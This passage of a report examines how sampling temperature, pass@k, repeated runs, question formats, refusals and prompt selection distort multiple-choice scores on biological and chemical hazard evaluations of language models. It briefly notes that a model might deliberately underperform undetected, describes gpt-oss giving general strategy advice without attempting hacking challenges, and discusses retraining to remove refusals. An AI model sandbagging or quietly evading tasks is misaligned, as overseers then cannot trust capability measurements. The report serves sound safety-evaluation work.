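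Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. In the first, the model is always right at $T = 0$ and gets worse as the temperature rises. In the second, it is always wrong at $T = 0$, improves up to some best temperature and then gets worse again. The constructed test has both kinds of question. Accuracy on the known questions starts at 100% and falls, while accuracy on the misconception questions starts at zero and rises as the model gives its preferred wrong answer less often. The constructed model never gets worse on the misconception questions, but only because it can't produce anything except the four answer letters.

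To compare questions, Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed to solve it with a probability of 63 percent. If the chance of success per attempt is $P$, the hardness is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-P)}.$$

They prove that an extra attempt adds most to pass@k on questions whose hardness equals $k$. Much easier questions are already solved and much harder ones remain unsolved, whatever the temperature. Since the best temperature differs on average between easy and hard questions, it also depends on $k$. The best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some values of $k$, but choosing one temperature for each $k$ achieved most of that gain.

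This advice is useful for programming, where tests can confirm a success, but it misleads testers on multiple-choice questions. A blind guesser has $P = 0.25$ on four options, which gives a hardness of 3.5, so at $k = 10$ every question counts as easy once the model spreads its answers evenly. Choosing the temperature with the highest pass@10 on the constructed test would give a setting of about 5, at which the model is right on only a third of its attempts. The 15 options in the multiple-choice test reduce the problem, but a blind guesser still has a pass@10 of 49.8 percent.

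### What repeated runs are good for

Repeating a test makes the mean accuracy steadier, but only up to a point. More attempts average out the differences in a model's answers, but not the variation due to the choice of questions. Another set on the same subject might include more or fewer questions that the model can answer.

Suppose a test has $N$ questions, the model answers each one $k$ times, and $p_i$ is its chance of being right on question $i$. The variance of the mean accuracy is

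$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$ between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between attempts at one question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. More runs shrink only the second term. On the constructed test, the differences between attempts contribute 3.1 points to the standard error with one run and 1.0 with ten. The choice of questions contributes 3.9 points however many runs there are.

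For a model that scores 65 percent on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, the standard error after one run is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/408}$, or 2.4 points, so the interval is about 4.6 points either way. The effect of further runs depends on how consistent the model is:

| Runs | Same answer every time | Same mix of variation as the constructed test | Right 65% of the time on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
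| 1 | ±4.6 | ±4.6 | ±4.6 |
| 2 | ±4.6 | ±4.2 | ±3.3 |
| 10 | ±4.6 | ±3.7 | ±1.5 |
| Unlimited | ±4.6 | ±3.6 | 0 |

Meta reports 64.6 percent, plus or minus 4.5, for its Code World Model on these questions, and 65.9 percent, plus or minus 4.6, for Qwen3-Coder. It ran each text-only test enough times to collect at least 625 answers, which took two runs for this 408-question test. It estimated the intervals with a bootstrap. It drew 408 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, drew attempts at each question in the same way, and averaged the scores. It repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages to get the interval.

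Resampling both questions and attempts overstates the variation between attempts, by 50% when there are two runs. Allowing for this, the bootstrap would give about 4.4 points for the middle column and 4.0 for the right-hand one. The reported intervals are therefore compatible with a model that mostly repeats its answers or with a mix like the constructed one, but hardly with a model that is equally unsure of every question.

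The same report gives two sets of average scores for Code World Model, and they agree to within 0.4 points. When Meta compared system prompts, the model without a prompt scored 32.3 percent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 24.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.4 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. In the main results, the scores are 32.7, 23.8 and 31.2 percent. The two sets presumably come from separate runs, since they differ slightly. The reported intervals are much wider, at 5.8 to 7.8 points either way, almost entirely because each test has only 100 to 200 questions.

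Treating repeated attempts as new questions badly understates the uncertainty. Meta ran the 100 pathogen questions seven times and reported an interval of 7.8 points. Treating the 700 answers as independent would have given an interval of 3.4 points.

A plus-or-minus figure can also refer to runs alone, like the standard deviation of 3.2 points over ten runs that OpenAI gave with GPT-5's 53.7 percent on the pathogen test. The average of ten such runs is accurate to about 1 point as a measure of how the model does on those 100 questions. As a measure of its knowledge of the subject, it is much less certain. The total variance of a single run at that score is 0.00249, and the runs account for 0.00102 of it, so the questions contribute the remaining 0.00146, or a standard error of 3.8 points. (This assumes that OpenAI used all 100 questions, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard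 deviation.)

For a fixed number of answers, new questions therefore reduce the standard error more than new runs do. If a model resembles the constructed one, 1,000 answers to 1,000 different questions give a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 for ten answers to each of 100 questions. But good hazard questions are expensive to write and hard to publish safely, so testers often can't get more of them.

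Repeated runs help most when the questions stay the same, as when a developer compares two versions of a model. For example, the version of the constructed model that has learned ten more answers has a mean accuracy 6.9 points higher than the original. With one run of each version, random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of 4.2 points, so the gain could be mistaken for noise. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the gain is clear. The difficulty of the questions hardly matters here because both versions answer the same ones.

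Repeating the test at a temperature of 0 does not average out lucky guesses. Renze and Guven recommend that setting for problem solving because it makes results reproducible, but a reproducible score can still contain luck. On the 30 unknown questions, a model at $T = 0$ settles on one arbitrary option per question, and the number it gets right has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Further runs repeat the same picks. At $T = 1$ the model makes new guesses in each run, and averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 points. Shuffling the options between runs may help a little at $T = 0$, if the model's arbitrary preferences depend on position.

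### Which settings to report

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has two levels for each item, a minimum and full credit. For elicitation, the minimum includes a brief description of the sampling strategy, such as taking the best of several answers, and full credit also requires the temperature. For results, the minimum is a suitable summary score, such as the mean or the maximum, with a measure of uncertainty, and full credit also requires the number of runs.

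A report could therefore meet the minimum on these points by giving a pass@10 and an interval but no temperature. For the constructed model, the reader couldn't tell whether the difference between 79 and 95 percent came from knowledge or settings. The standard also lets the evaluator choose the uncertainty measure, so the interval may not account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

One of the standard's model texts would be misleading if a developer applied it to multiple choice. It describes a procedure for all evaluations that includes sampling five responses per question and keeping the highest-scoring one. On four-option questions this is pass@5, and guessing alone would score 76.3 percent on average. The standard also suggests reporting the maximum score across runs, because a single dangerous answer can matter. This distorts multiple-choice results much less, though luck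 still raises the score. On the constructed test, the best of ten full runs would average about 60 percent, compared with a mean of 55.7 percent and a pass@10 of 87.5 percent.

Meta's report meets the stricter requirement. It lists the settings for each model, which it took from the developers' recommendations or their own capability reports:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
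| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 (1.0 for hacking tasks) | 1.00 | none |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 | 1.00 | none |
| Code World Model | 1.0 | 0.95 | none |

The settings differ a good deal, which probably matters little for the average scores Meta reports in biology and chemistry. Under pass@10, the same settings would favour models with more varied answers. For the hacking tasks, where Meta did use pass@10, it raised the temperature of Llama 4 Maverick, one of its earlier models, from 0 to 1.0 so that the attempts would differ.

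Pan and colleagues also list their settings, a temperature of 0 for all models they accessed through a developer's online interface and mostly 1.0 for models they ran themselves. Developers have not always been as open. Renze and Guven note that OpenAI changed the default from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining either value, and that its GPT-4 report called the temperatures used for benchmarks a "best-guess". If a developer's interface doesn't let users choose the temperature, outside testers can't check how much a score depends on it and should at least say so.

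To interpret a score from repeated multiple-choice attempts, a reader needs:

- the temperature and any cut-off such as top-p or top-k, separately for each model;
- whether the model reasoned before answering, and how many tokens it could use;
- the number of runs, and whether the order of the options changed between them;
- the rule for combining attempts, including how it treats ties and refusals;
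- the uncertainty interval, and whether it covers the choice of questions as well as the attempts.

Developers could add a small table of how many questions the model got right in zero, one, two and so on up to all ten of its attempts, without revealing any hazardous content. From those eleven numbers, a reader could calculate the mean accuracy, pass@k for any $k$ up to ten, and both parts of the uncertainty. The constructed model's table would show a large group of questions with nine or ten right answers, another with none or one, and some scattered around two or three, where the model guesses.

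## Question formats that leave less room for guessing

A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions gets a quarter of them right on average, whatever the temperature or number of runs. Testers can lower this score by asking for several answers at once, lengthening the list of options, merging the options of several questions, or removing the options. Each change can also lower the scores of models that know some of the material, which matters to testers looking for the worst case.

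### Selecting every true statement

SecureBio's multiple-response format gives credit only for selecting all the true statements and no false ones, so a guesser who flips a coin for each of $n$ statements succeeds with probability $1/2^n$.

| Statements | One attempt | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% (1 in 16) | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% (1 in 32) | 27.2% | 95.8% |
| 7 | 0.8% (1 in 128) | 7.5% | 54.4% |
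| 10 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) | 1.0% | 9.3% |

Random guessing gives a pass@10 of about 27 percent on a question with five statements, compared with 94.4 percent on a question with four options. The format slows the inflation from repeated attempts but doesn't stop it. If a test had equal numbers of questions at each length from four to ten statements, guessing would give a pass@10 of 14.8 percent, and nearly three quarters of that would come from the questions with four or five statements.

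These figures assume that half the statements are true. If 70 percent are true, a guesser who ticks every box gets a five-statement question right 16.8 percent of the time. A guesser who ticks each box with a probability of 70 percent is right on only 6.6 percent of single attempts, but reaches a pass@10 of 43 percent because the selection varies between attempts.

Real answer keys can be lopsided in this way. For each exam paper in Vietnam's school-leaving exams, Nguyen and colleagues chose a fixed answer using only the other papers. That answer, "true, true, false, false", beat random guessing on most papers. Under exact-match scoring, a candidate who gave it for every four-statement question without reading any of them would get 14.5 percent right, compared with 6.25 percent if the key were balanced.

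Shuffling the statements removes patterns in where the true ones appear, but not in how many are true. If every four-statement question has exactly two true statements, a guesser who notices this has a one in six chance of picking the right pair. Testers who hold the answer key can work out the score a guesser could reach by finding the best rule that ignores the text. They could also publish the share of true statements without revealing any content.

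However, the format hides partial knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets 59 percent of five-statement questions right and 35 percent of ten-statement ones. In practice, errors cluster somewhat within questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6 percent of the statements correctly and got all four right on 81.0 percent of the questions, compared with the 73.5 percent expected if errors were independent.

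*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a general benchmark of select-all-that-apply questions, found a larger gap. More than 80 percent of the answers each model selected were correct, yet no model matched the key exactly on more than 42 percent of the questions. Nearly all models selected too few answers, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit to a model that finds four out of five relevant factors, even though those four would still help an attacker.

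Errors in the answer key also have a larger effect. If experts have mislabelled 2 percent of the statements, about 18 percent of ten-statement questions contain at least one mistake, and a model that judges every statement correctly will fail those questions. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, which suggests that such errors may occur in practice.

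### Virology questions in two formats

In December 2024, OpenAI tested o1 on 350 single-select virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. It scored 59 percent, 18 percentage points more than GPT-4o. SecureBio later reported that o3, a newer OpenAI model, scored 43.8 percent on the 322 questions of the multiple-response test. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's models became worse at virology, because the two tests used different question formats.

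Much of the difference probably comes from the format. If the single-select questions had four options, the classical correction for guessing lowers o1's score from 59 to 45.3 percent. The multiple-response questions have at least four statements, so o3's corrected score is between 40.1 and 43.7 percent. The small remaining gap may have other causes, such as the two sets containing different questions, or a model being able to answer a single-select question by finding the best of a few options even when it couldn't judge each one separately.

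Expert scores on the multiple-response test also can't serve as a baseline for the single-select version. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the multiple-response test, and comparing that with o1's 59 percent on the single-select version would overstate o1's lead. OpenAI's account of the single-select version gives no expert score. Reflection AI compares its Beam model with experts on the same format. Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only multiple-response questions, and experts scored 21.1 percent.

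### More options, and options that give the answer away

Using ten options instead of four lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25 to 10 percent. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can often score higher than that, because some wrong options look less plausible than the right one.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 39 percent of the time on unseen items from MMLU, a set of four-option college questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it was right 41 percent of the time, about four times the 10 percent expected from random guessing. A language model wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the right ones. Without this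 training, Qwen3-4B still got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave models only the answer options from three datasets, without the questions. The models beat a majority baseline (the score from always giving the most common answer) in 11 of 12 cases, according to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026). That paper tried the same method on a four-option legal benchmark and found no sign that the options gave away the answers, which it attributes to how the options were written rather than to the subject.

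Later models are better at answering multiple-choice questions from the answer choices alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks without showing them the questions, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason first improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

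Balepur and colleagues also read the models' reasoning to see how they answered without the question. Some picked an option for a silly reason, such as being the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if its answer was right and 9 percent of the time if its answer was wrong.

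A model that can reconstruct a virology question from its four answer options knows some virology, so subtracting its whole options-only score as luck would understate its knowledge. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 12 current models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions on medical tests from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a way to separate reconstruction from luck. A model answers from the options and then guesses the question, and a second model checks whether that guess means the same as the original. Testers could use this procedure on hazard questions before relying on a guessing floor of 25 percent.

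In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built two reduced versions of WMDP's biology section to resist shortcuts. One keeps the multiple-choice format. The other is a cloze test, in which the model sees only the question and the tester compares the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Some WMDP questions make sense only with their options, so they don't suit a cloze test. The cloze test also still has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent by chance.

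### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the questions and change what surrounds them. In their method, called answer pooling, the tester takes several questions on one topic and merges all their options into a single shuffled list. The model has to assign an option to every question and may use each option only once. Five four-option questions give a pool of 20. With $N$ questions and $M$ options in the pool, the chance of guessing the whole group right is

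$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!} = \frac{15!}{20!} = \frac{1}{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 5 in 10 million. Guessing the same five questions separately succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

A model that recognises the right answer should do equally well in both formats, provided no other option in the pool also fits the question. A model that got there by ruling out three bad options may now fall for another question's answer. Eltahir and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses through pooling its elimination credit. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, they made 83 groups of five:

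| Model | Separate questions | Pooled | Elimination credit | Whole groups right, separate | Whole groups right, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 points | 55.4% | 34.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 points | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.8% | 27.2% | 11.6 points | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.9% | 1.2 points | 0% | 0% |

The models answered without reasoning at length, so their scores are lower than they could be. The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the losses, because when Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with answers from unrelated groups on QuALITY, a reading test, every text model did at least as well as it did on separate questions.

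The name "elimination credit" is slightly misleading, because part of the credit comes from luck. The classical correction implies that gpt-oss-120b can answer 54 percent of GPQA questions without guessing. If it guessed evenly among all the options on the rest, moving from four options to 20 would lower its score by 9.2 points. Ruling out options would then account for the other 5.5 of its 14.7 points of elimination credit.

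Gemma 3 12B shows a more serious problem. By the same reasoning, it should have lost about 18 points, but it lost only 1.2. It could probably tell which four options belonged to each question, so it wasn't guessing among all 20. On QuALITY, between 82 and 97 percent of the models' picks came from the question's own four options, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A model that knows none of the answers but can match options to questions has a one-in-four chance on each question and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the whole group right. The floor of 5 in 10 million applies only if the model can't match them.

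Pooling also gives little protection if the tester scores each question separately by pass@k. A guesser who spreads picks over all 20 options has a one-in-20 chance on each attempt at a question, which gives a pass@10 of 40 percent. Giving credit only when a whole group is correct solves this but discards a lot of information. If the tester split the constructed test's 100 questions randomly into groups of five, only about 3 percent of groups would consist entirely of the 50 questions the model can answer without guessing, so its score would be close to zero.

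Pooling is attractive for hazard tests because it needs no new questions, but someone must check that no option answers two questions. On QuALITY, screening models flagged 7.5 percent of the questions, and the flagged questions appeared in 83 of 300 groups. For pathogen questions, experts would have to do this check.

Deleting some right answers from the pool also tests whether a model notices that an answer is missing. When 40 percent of the right answers were removed from QuALITY, seven of the eight open models still answered at least 87 percent of the questions whose right answer was missing. A novice relying on such a model would get a confident reply even when no good one existed.

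### Taking the options away

The most thorough change is to remove the options and have the model write its answer. OpenAI did this with 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test written by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes the result of following a faulty protocol and asks how to fix the protocol. OpenAI considered the open-ended version harder and more realistic. In the o1 tests, every model scored below the median scientist's 42 percent on the open-ended questions, although all of them beat the median expert on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge.

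To grade written answers, Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the reference answer and decides only whether the written answer means the same. That is easier than deciding whether an answer is true. On maths problems, where software can check the result, they measured agreement with the correct verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models got credit for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

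Another version, in which the model judges each option separately, resembles the multiple-response format. Its average score was about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent for the open-ended format, but its question-by-question agreement with that format was only 0.43. A multiple-response score can therefore be about right overall while giving credit for the wrong questions.

To test automated grading of answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 responses from four leading models on each of two benchmarks. The better matchers, language models that check a response against a reference answer, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20 percent without the answer options, and the best model scored 60 percent. The ranking of the models also changed.

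Many questions can't be converted to an open-ended format. More than half of the items relied on their options to make clear what kind of answer was wanted, or had more than one right answer, and the remainder leaned towards science and maths. WMDP would have the same problem. One of its biology questions asks for a challenge in building a genetic system for large viruses and a possible solution, and without options many replies would be correct. If the tester has only one reference answer, the other correct replies are marked wrong and the score understates what the model knows. A list of acceptable answers helps but takes more expert time.

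Grading errors create a new floor for scores. If a grader accepts a share $e$ of wrong answers, a model that knows nothing can score up to $1-(1-e)^k$ on pass@k. In *From Small to Large*, the grading model rejected all 482 answers that repeated a wrong option word for word, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.6 percent, which would put the pass@10 floor at 6 percent. The error rate could be higher for paraphrased answers, which are harder to judge. The real floor may also be lower, since a grader will tend to reject the same wrong answer each time.

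A model can also get several attempts at an open-ended question by giving a vague answer, such as one that names five possible faults in a protocol. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well their matchers handle such answers. Testers should ask for one answer and mark only that. Reflection AI's open-ended biology test gives its jury of three models more guidance, with a reference explanation and an expert's list of required content and relevant errors. However, all three jurors were among the 13 models being compared, and a juror may score answers that resemble its own too highly.

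### When repeated attempts become informative again

The constructed test can be rewritten in each format. Suppose the model's chances of answering correctly stay the same on the 50 known and 20 misconception questions, and it guesses blindly on the 30 unknown questions in whatever way the format allows.

| Format | Guesser, one attempt | Guesser, pass@10 | Model, mean accuracy | Model, pass@10 |
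|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-select, four options | 25.0% | 94.4% | 55.7% | 87.5% |
| Pooled, 20 options, each question scored | 5.0% | 40.1% | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| Multiple-response, five statements | 3.1% | 27.2% | 49.1% | 67.4% |
| Written answer, perfect grader | about 0% | about 0% | 48.2% | 59.2% |
| Written answer, grader accepts 2% of wrong answers | 2.0% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 66.7% |

Mean accuracy is close to the true 50 percent in every format except the first. Pass@10 is more sensitive. For example, a grader that errs 2 percent of the time adds one point to the model's mean accuracy but 7.5 points to its pass@10.

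With written answers and a perfect grader, the pass@10 of 59.2 percent includes no lucky guesses. It consists of the 50 known questions and about nine misconception questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. Those correct answers to misconception questions are new information, because a model is unlikely to write a correct repair for a failed protocol by chance.

Pass@k is therefore worth using when the number of attempts is far smaller than the number a guesser would need to get the right answer. To keep a guesser's pass@k score under 5 percent, a tester can make about 50 attempts at a ten-statement question but only one at a five-statement question. If a grader accepts 0.6 percent of wrong answers, the limit is about eight attempts.

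The user must still be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Protocol repairs partly meet this condition, because someone with a laboratory can try a suggested fix and see whether the experiment works. Pass@3 or pass@5 on open-ended protocol questions might therefore describe a real user reasonably well, but pass@100 would assume that the user runs a hundred experiments.

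## What a low score shows about missing knowledge

Developers often cite a low score as evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. It is harder to show that a model lacks this knowledge than that it has it. A model that writes a correct fix for a failed protocol has shown that it can, but a model may get a question wrong for reasons other than ignorance.

In the system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI says it tries to test the "worst known case" by using extra training, prompting and scaffolding (the software and tools around a model). It still treats the results as a lower bound on the risk, because other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

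The same card describes such a case. METR, a research non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, tested an early version of o1. With METR's basic scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding slightly, o1 beat that model's earlier result and roughly matched people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70 percent of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools.

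A multiple-choice score is not strictly a lower bound on what a model knows, because lucky guesses can raise it. Poor elicitation can also lower it. A score of 30 percent on four-option questions could come from a model that knows about 7 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, or from one that knows nearly half the answers but refuses every second question. Correcting for guessing accounts for lucky guesses, but the tester still has to rule out other reasons for wrong answers.

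### Refusals, unreadable answers and no room to reason

A model that refuses to answer can score zero on questions it could otherwise answer. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness if testers mark refusals as wrong. Suppose the constructed model refuses to answer 40 of the 50 questions it knows. Its mean accuracy falls from 55.7 to 18.1 percent, which is lower than a blind guesser would score, even though its knowledge has not changed.

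The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. For o1, OpenAI tested research versions without the released model's additional safety training. As a precaution, its Safety Advisory Group then gave the released model the same risk rating as the research version.

Removing refusals can damage a model, so a low score afterward may reflect that damage rather than missing knowledge. Comparing the model's scores on harmless questions before and after refusals are removed helps check for this. Wallace and colleagues found that their helpful-only version of gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its performance on tests such as GPQA. If those scores had dropped, a low score on hazardous biology would have been hard to interpret.

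When refusals are rare, they can't change the score much. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 percent of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7 percent of its chemistry questions. The model scored 73.3 percent on chemistry, so even if Meta counted refusals as wrong and the model would have answered all of them correctly, its score would rise only to 75.0 percent. That increase is well within the reported interval of plus or minus 4.3 points.

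The same model refused more often on Meta's private questions about laboratory work with dangerous agents, which Meta's experts had developed from the stages of planning an attack. It refused 3.8 percent of the single-select questions and 3.3 percent of the multiple-response ones. Refusals may therefore be most common on the questions that matter most, in which case a low average refusal rate across many tests is less reassuring than it seems.

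A model can also avoid a task without openly refusing. On some hacking challenges, Meta saw gpt-oss-120b offer general advice about strategy instead of trying to break in. On a multiple-choice test, a model could similarly discuss the options and never pick one. The scoring software would probably record this as an unreadable answer, along with formatting errors.

Testers should report the share of replies from which they couldn't extract a choice. A model with a score of 58 percent and 10 percent unreadable replies might have scored as high as 68 percent, so testers should fix the formatting problem before drawing conclusions.

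Reading the answer from the label probabilities avoids both problems but gives the model no room to reason. A low single-pass score from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge until the tester has repeated the test with written answers and a generous token limit. For a model without conversational training, the single pass may be fairer, because it may not reliably write a usable answer.

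A model might also deliberately answer worse than it could, and none of the checks above would reliably detect this.

### Scores below the guessing floor

Some scores are too low for ignorance to explain. On the 408 four-option chemistry questions in WMDP, blind guessing gives 102 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{408 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.7.$$

Random guessing gives 81 or fewer right answers less than 1 percent of the time. A model that scores this low, about 20 percent, is probably telling the options apart in some way, because otherwise it would have no way of avoiding the right ones.

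A below-chance score could come from misconceptions like those in the constructed test or from errors in the answer key. If faulty software shifted every key by one position, a model that knew 80 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score only 5 percent. Scattered mistakes in the key are less likely to cause a below-chance total, because about four in five keys would have to be wrong to bring the same model down to 20 percent. They matter more within a small group of questions, where one careless author may have written all the keys.

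The calculation also assumes that the right answers are spread randomly over the four positions. If the question writers rarely put the right answer first, a model that always chooses A will score below 25 percent even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Shuffling the options rules out this explanation. Testers must also set aside refusals and unreadable replies, which earn no credit and can push any model's score below 25 percent.

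A below-chance score gives an attacker little help. Suppose a model is right on 15 percent of four-option questions. Someone who knows this and picks at random from the three options the model didn't choose will be right 28.3 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even if the model were always wrong, they would be right only a third of the time.

The model's second choice may be much more useful than its first. The right option always ranks second on the constructed misconception questions, so someone who took the model's second choice would be right every time. Testers who can see the probabilities their model gives each answer label can check whether the right option also ranks second on the questions it gets wrong.

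A model that scores close to 25 percent, as most people would expect from a model with no knowledge, may still know some of the answers. On 408 questions, the 95 percent interval around that score extends 4.2 points either way. Corrected for guessing, the upper end corresponds to knowing 5.6 percent of the answers, or about 23 questions. With only 100 questions, the upper end corresponds to knowing 11 percent.

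Misconceptions can also offset knowledge in the mean score. Suppose a model knows 10 of 100 answers, holds misconceptions on 36 and guesses on 54, with the same probabilities as in the constructed test. Its mean accuracy is 25.1 percent, although it answers ten questions correctly almost every time. If those ten questions concern one step in making a pathogen, the mean hides this important knowledge. Ten attempts at each question would reveal it, because a blind guesser gets at least nine out of ten right on a given question only about three times in 100,000.

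### Choosing the best prompt

Testers who worry about underestimating a model try several prompts and keep the best result. They can choose the best prompt for the whole test or separately for each question, and the two methods give very different scores.

Suppose a blind guesser answers every four-option question once under each of ten prompts. If the tester keeps the best prompt for each question, the result is a pass@10, and the guesser's expected score is 94.4 percent. If the tester instead keeps the single prompt with the highest total, the expected score is only about 1.5 standard deviations above 25 percent.

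| Questions in the test | Average prompt | Best of ten prompts for the whole test | Best of ten prompts for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 31.7% | 94.4% |
| 408 | 25.0% | 28.3% | 94.4% |
| 1,273 | 25.0% | 26.9% | 94.4% |

Choosing one prompt for the whole test still inflates the score somewhat through luck, but this effect shrinks as the test grows, whereas choosing a prompt for each question inflates the score by the same amount on a test of any length. An attacker without the answer key couldn't pick the best prompt for each question, but they could try several prompts on questions whose answers they already know and use the best one for the questions they care about.

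Testers can imitate this by choosing the prompt on some questions and reporting the score on others:

1. Fix the list of prompts and settings before testing.
2. Divide the questions at random into two halves, with a similar mix of topics in each.
3. Try every prompt on one half and choose the one with the highest total.
4. Report the score of that prompt on the other half.

Under this procedure a blind guesser's expected score is 25 percent, however many prompts the tester tries. The tester can use every question by swapping the halves, repeating the steps and averaging the two results. The procedure can slightly underestimate the model's score with its best prompt, because the tester may pick the wrong prompt by chance. With 204 questions in each half and a model like the constructed one, a real difference of 3 points between two prompts is about the size of the random error. A tester who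 wants the worst case can reduce this error by running each prompt several times.

Meta's comparison of six system prompts suggests that the gains from prompting can be modest. Across three SecureBio tests and a protocol test, its Code World Model averaged 32.4 percent with the default prompt and 35.2 percent with no system prompt. It averaged 35.5 percent with a one-line prompt that told it to take a deep breath and work step by step. A prompt that asked it to act as a panel of three experts did no better than the default.

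If Meta had used the best prompt for each of the four tests instead of no prompt, the average score would have risen by less than one percentage point, to 35.9 percent. The largest gain would have been on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from 31.4 to 34.0 percent, and some of that was probably luck. Meta compared the prompts on tests whose results it also reported, so its choice may suit those particular questions slightly, but the differences are so small that this hardly affects its conclusions.

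Wallace and colleagues kept these roles apart in their hacking tests of gpt-oss. They trained a version of the model on easier challenges, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and reported results on professional-level challenges that they had used in neither step. They left out this version's scores on the high-school and collegiate challenges because it had trained on them.

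### What further training brings out

Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so a low score from the released version doesn't show what the model could do after retraining. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Further training raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. Neither adds to what the model remembers, so the training probably revealed little knowledge beyond what the original model would have shown if it had not refused questions.

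The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, but lower on every other internal biology test. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, another open model, when that model could also use a browser.

The retrained model still fell short of the expert baseline on debugging laboratory protocols, although Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for this weakness. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score from the released model, because the retrained model was no longer refusing, had practised similar tasks and could search the web. An attacker with better data might succeed, and Wallace and colleagues list their small training sets among the study's limitations.

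WMDP could not cleanly measure the improvement from training, because the training data included its biology and chemistry questions. The model might have scored higher afterwards only because it remembered them. Testers who train a model to bring out its knowledge have to hold back some questions for the final measurement, as do testers who search for prompts.

According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry. A model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the evaluations.

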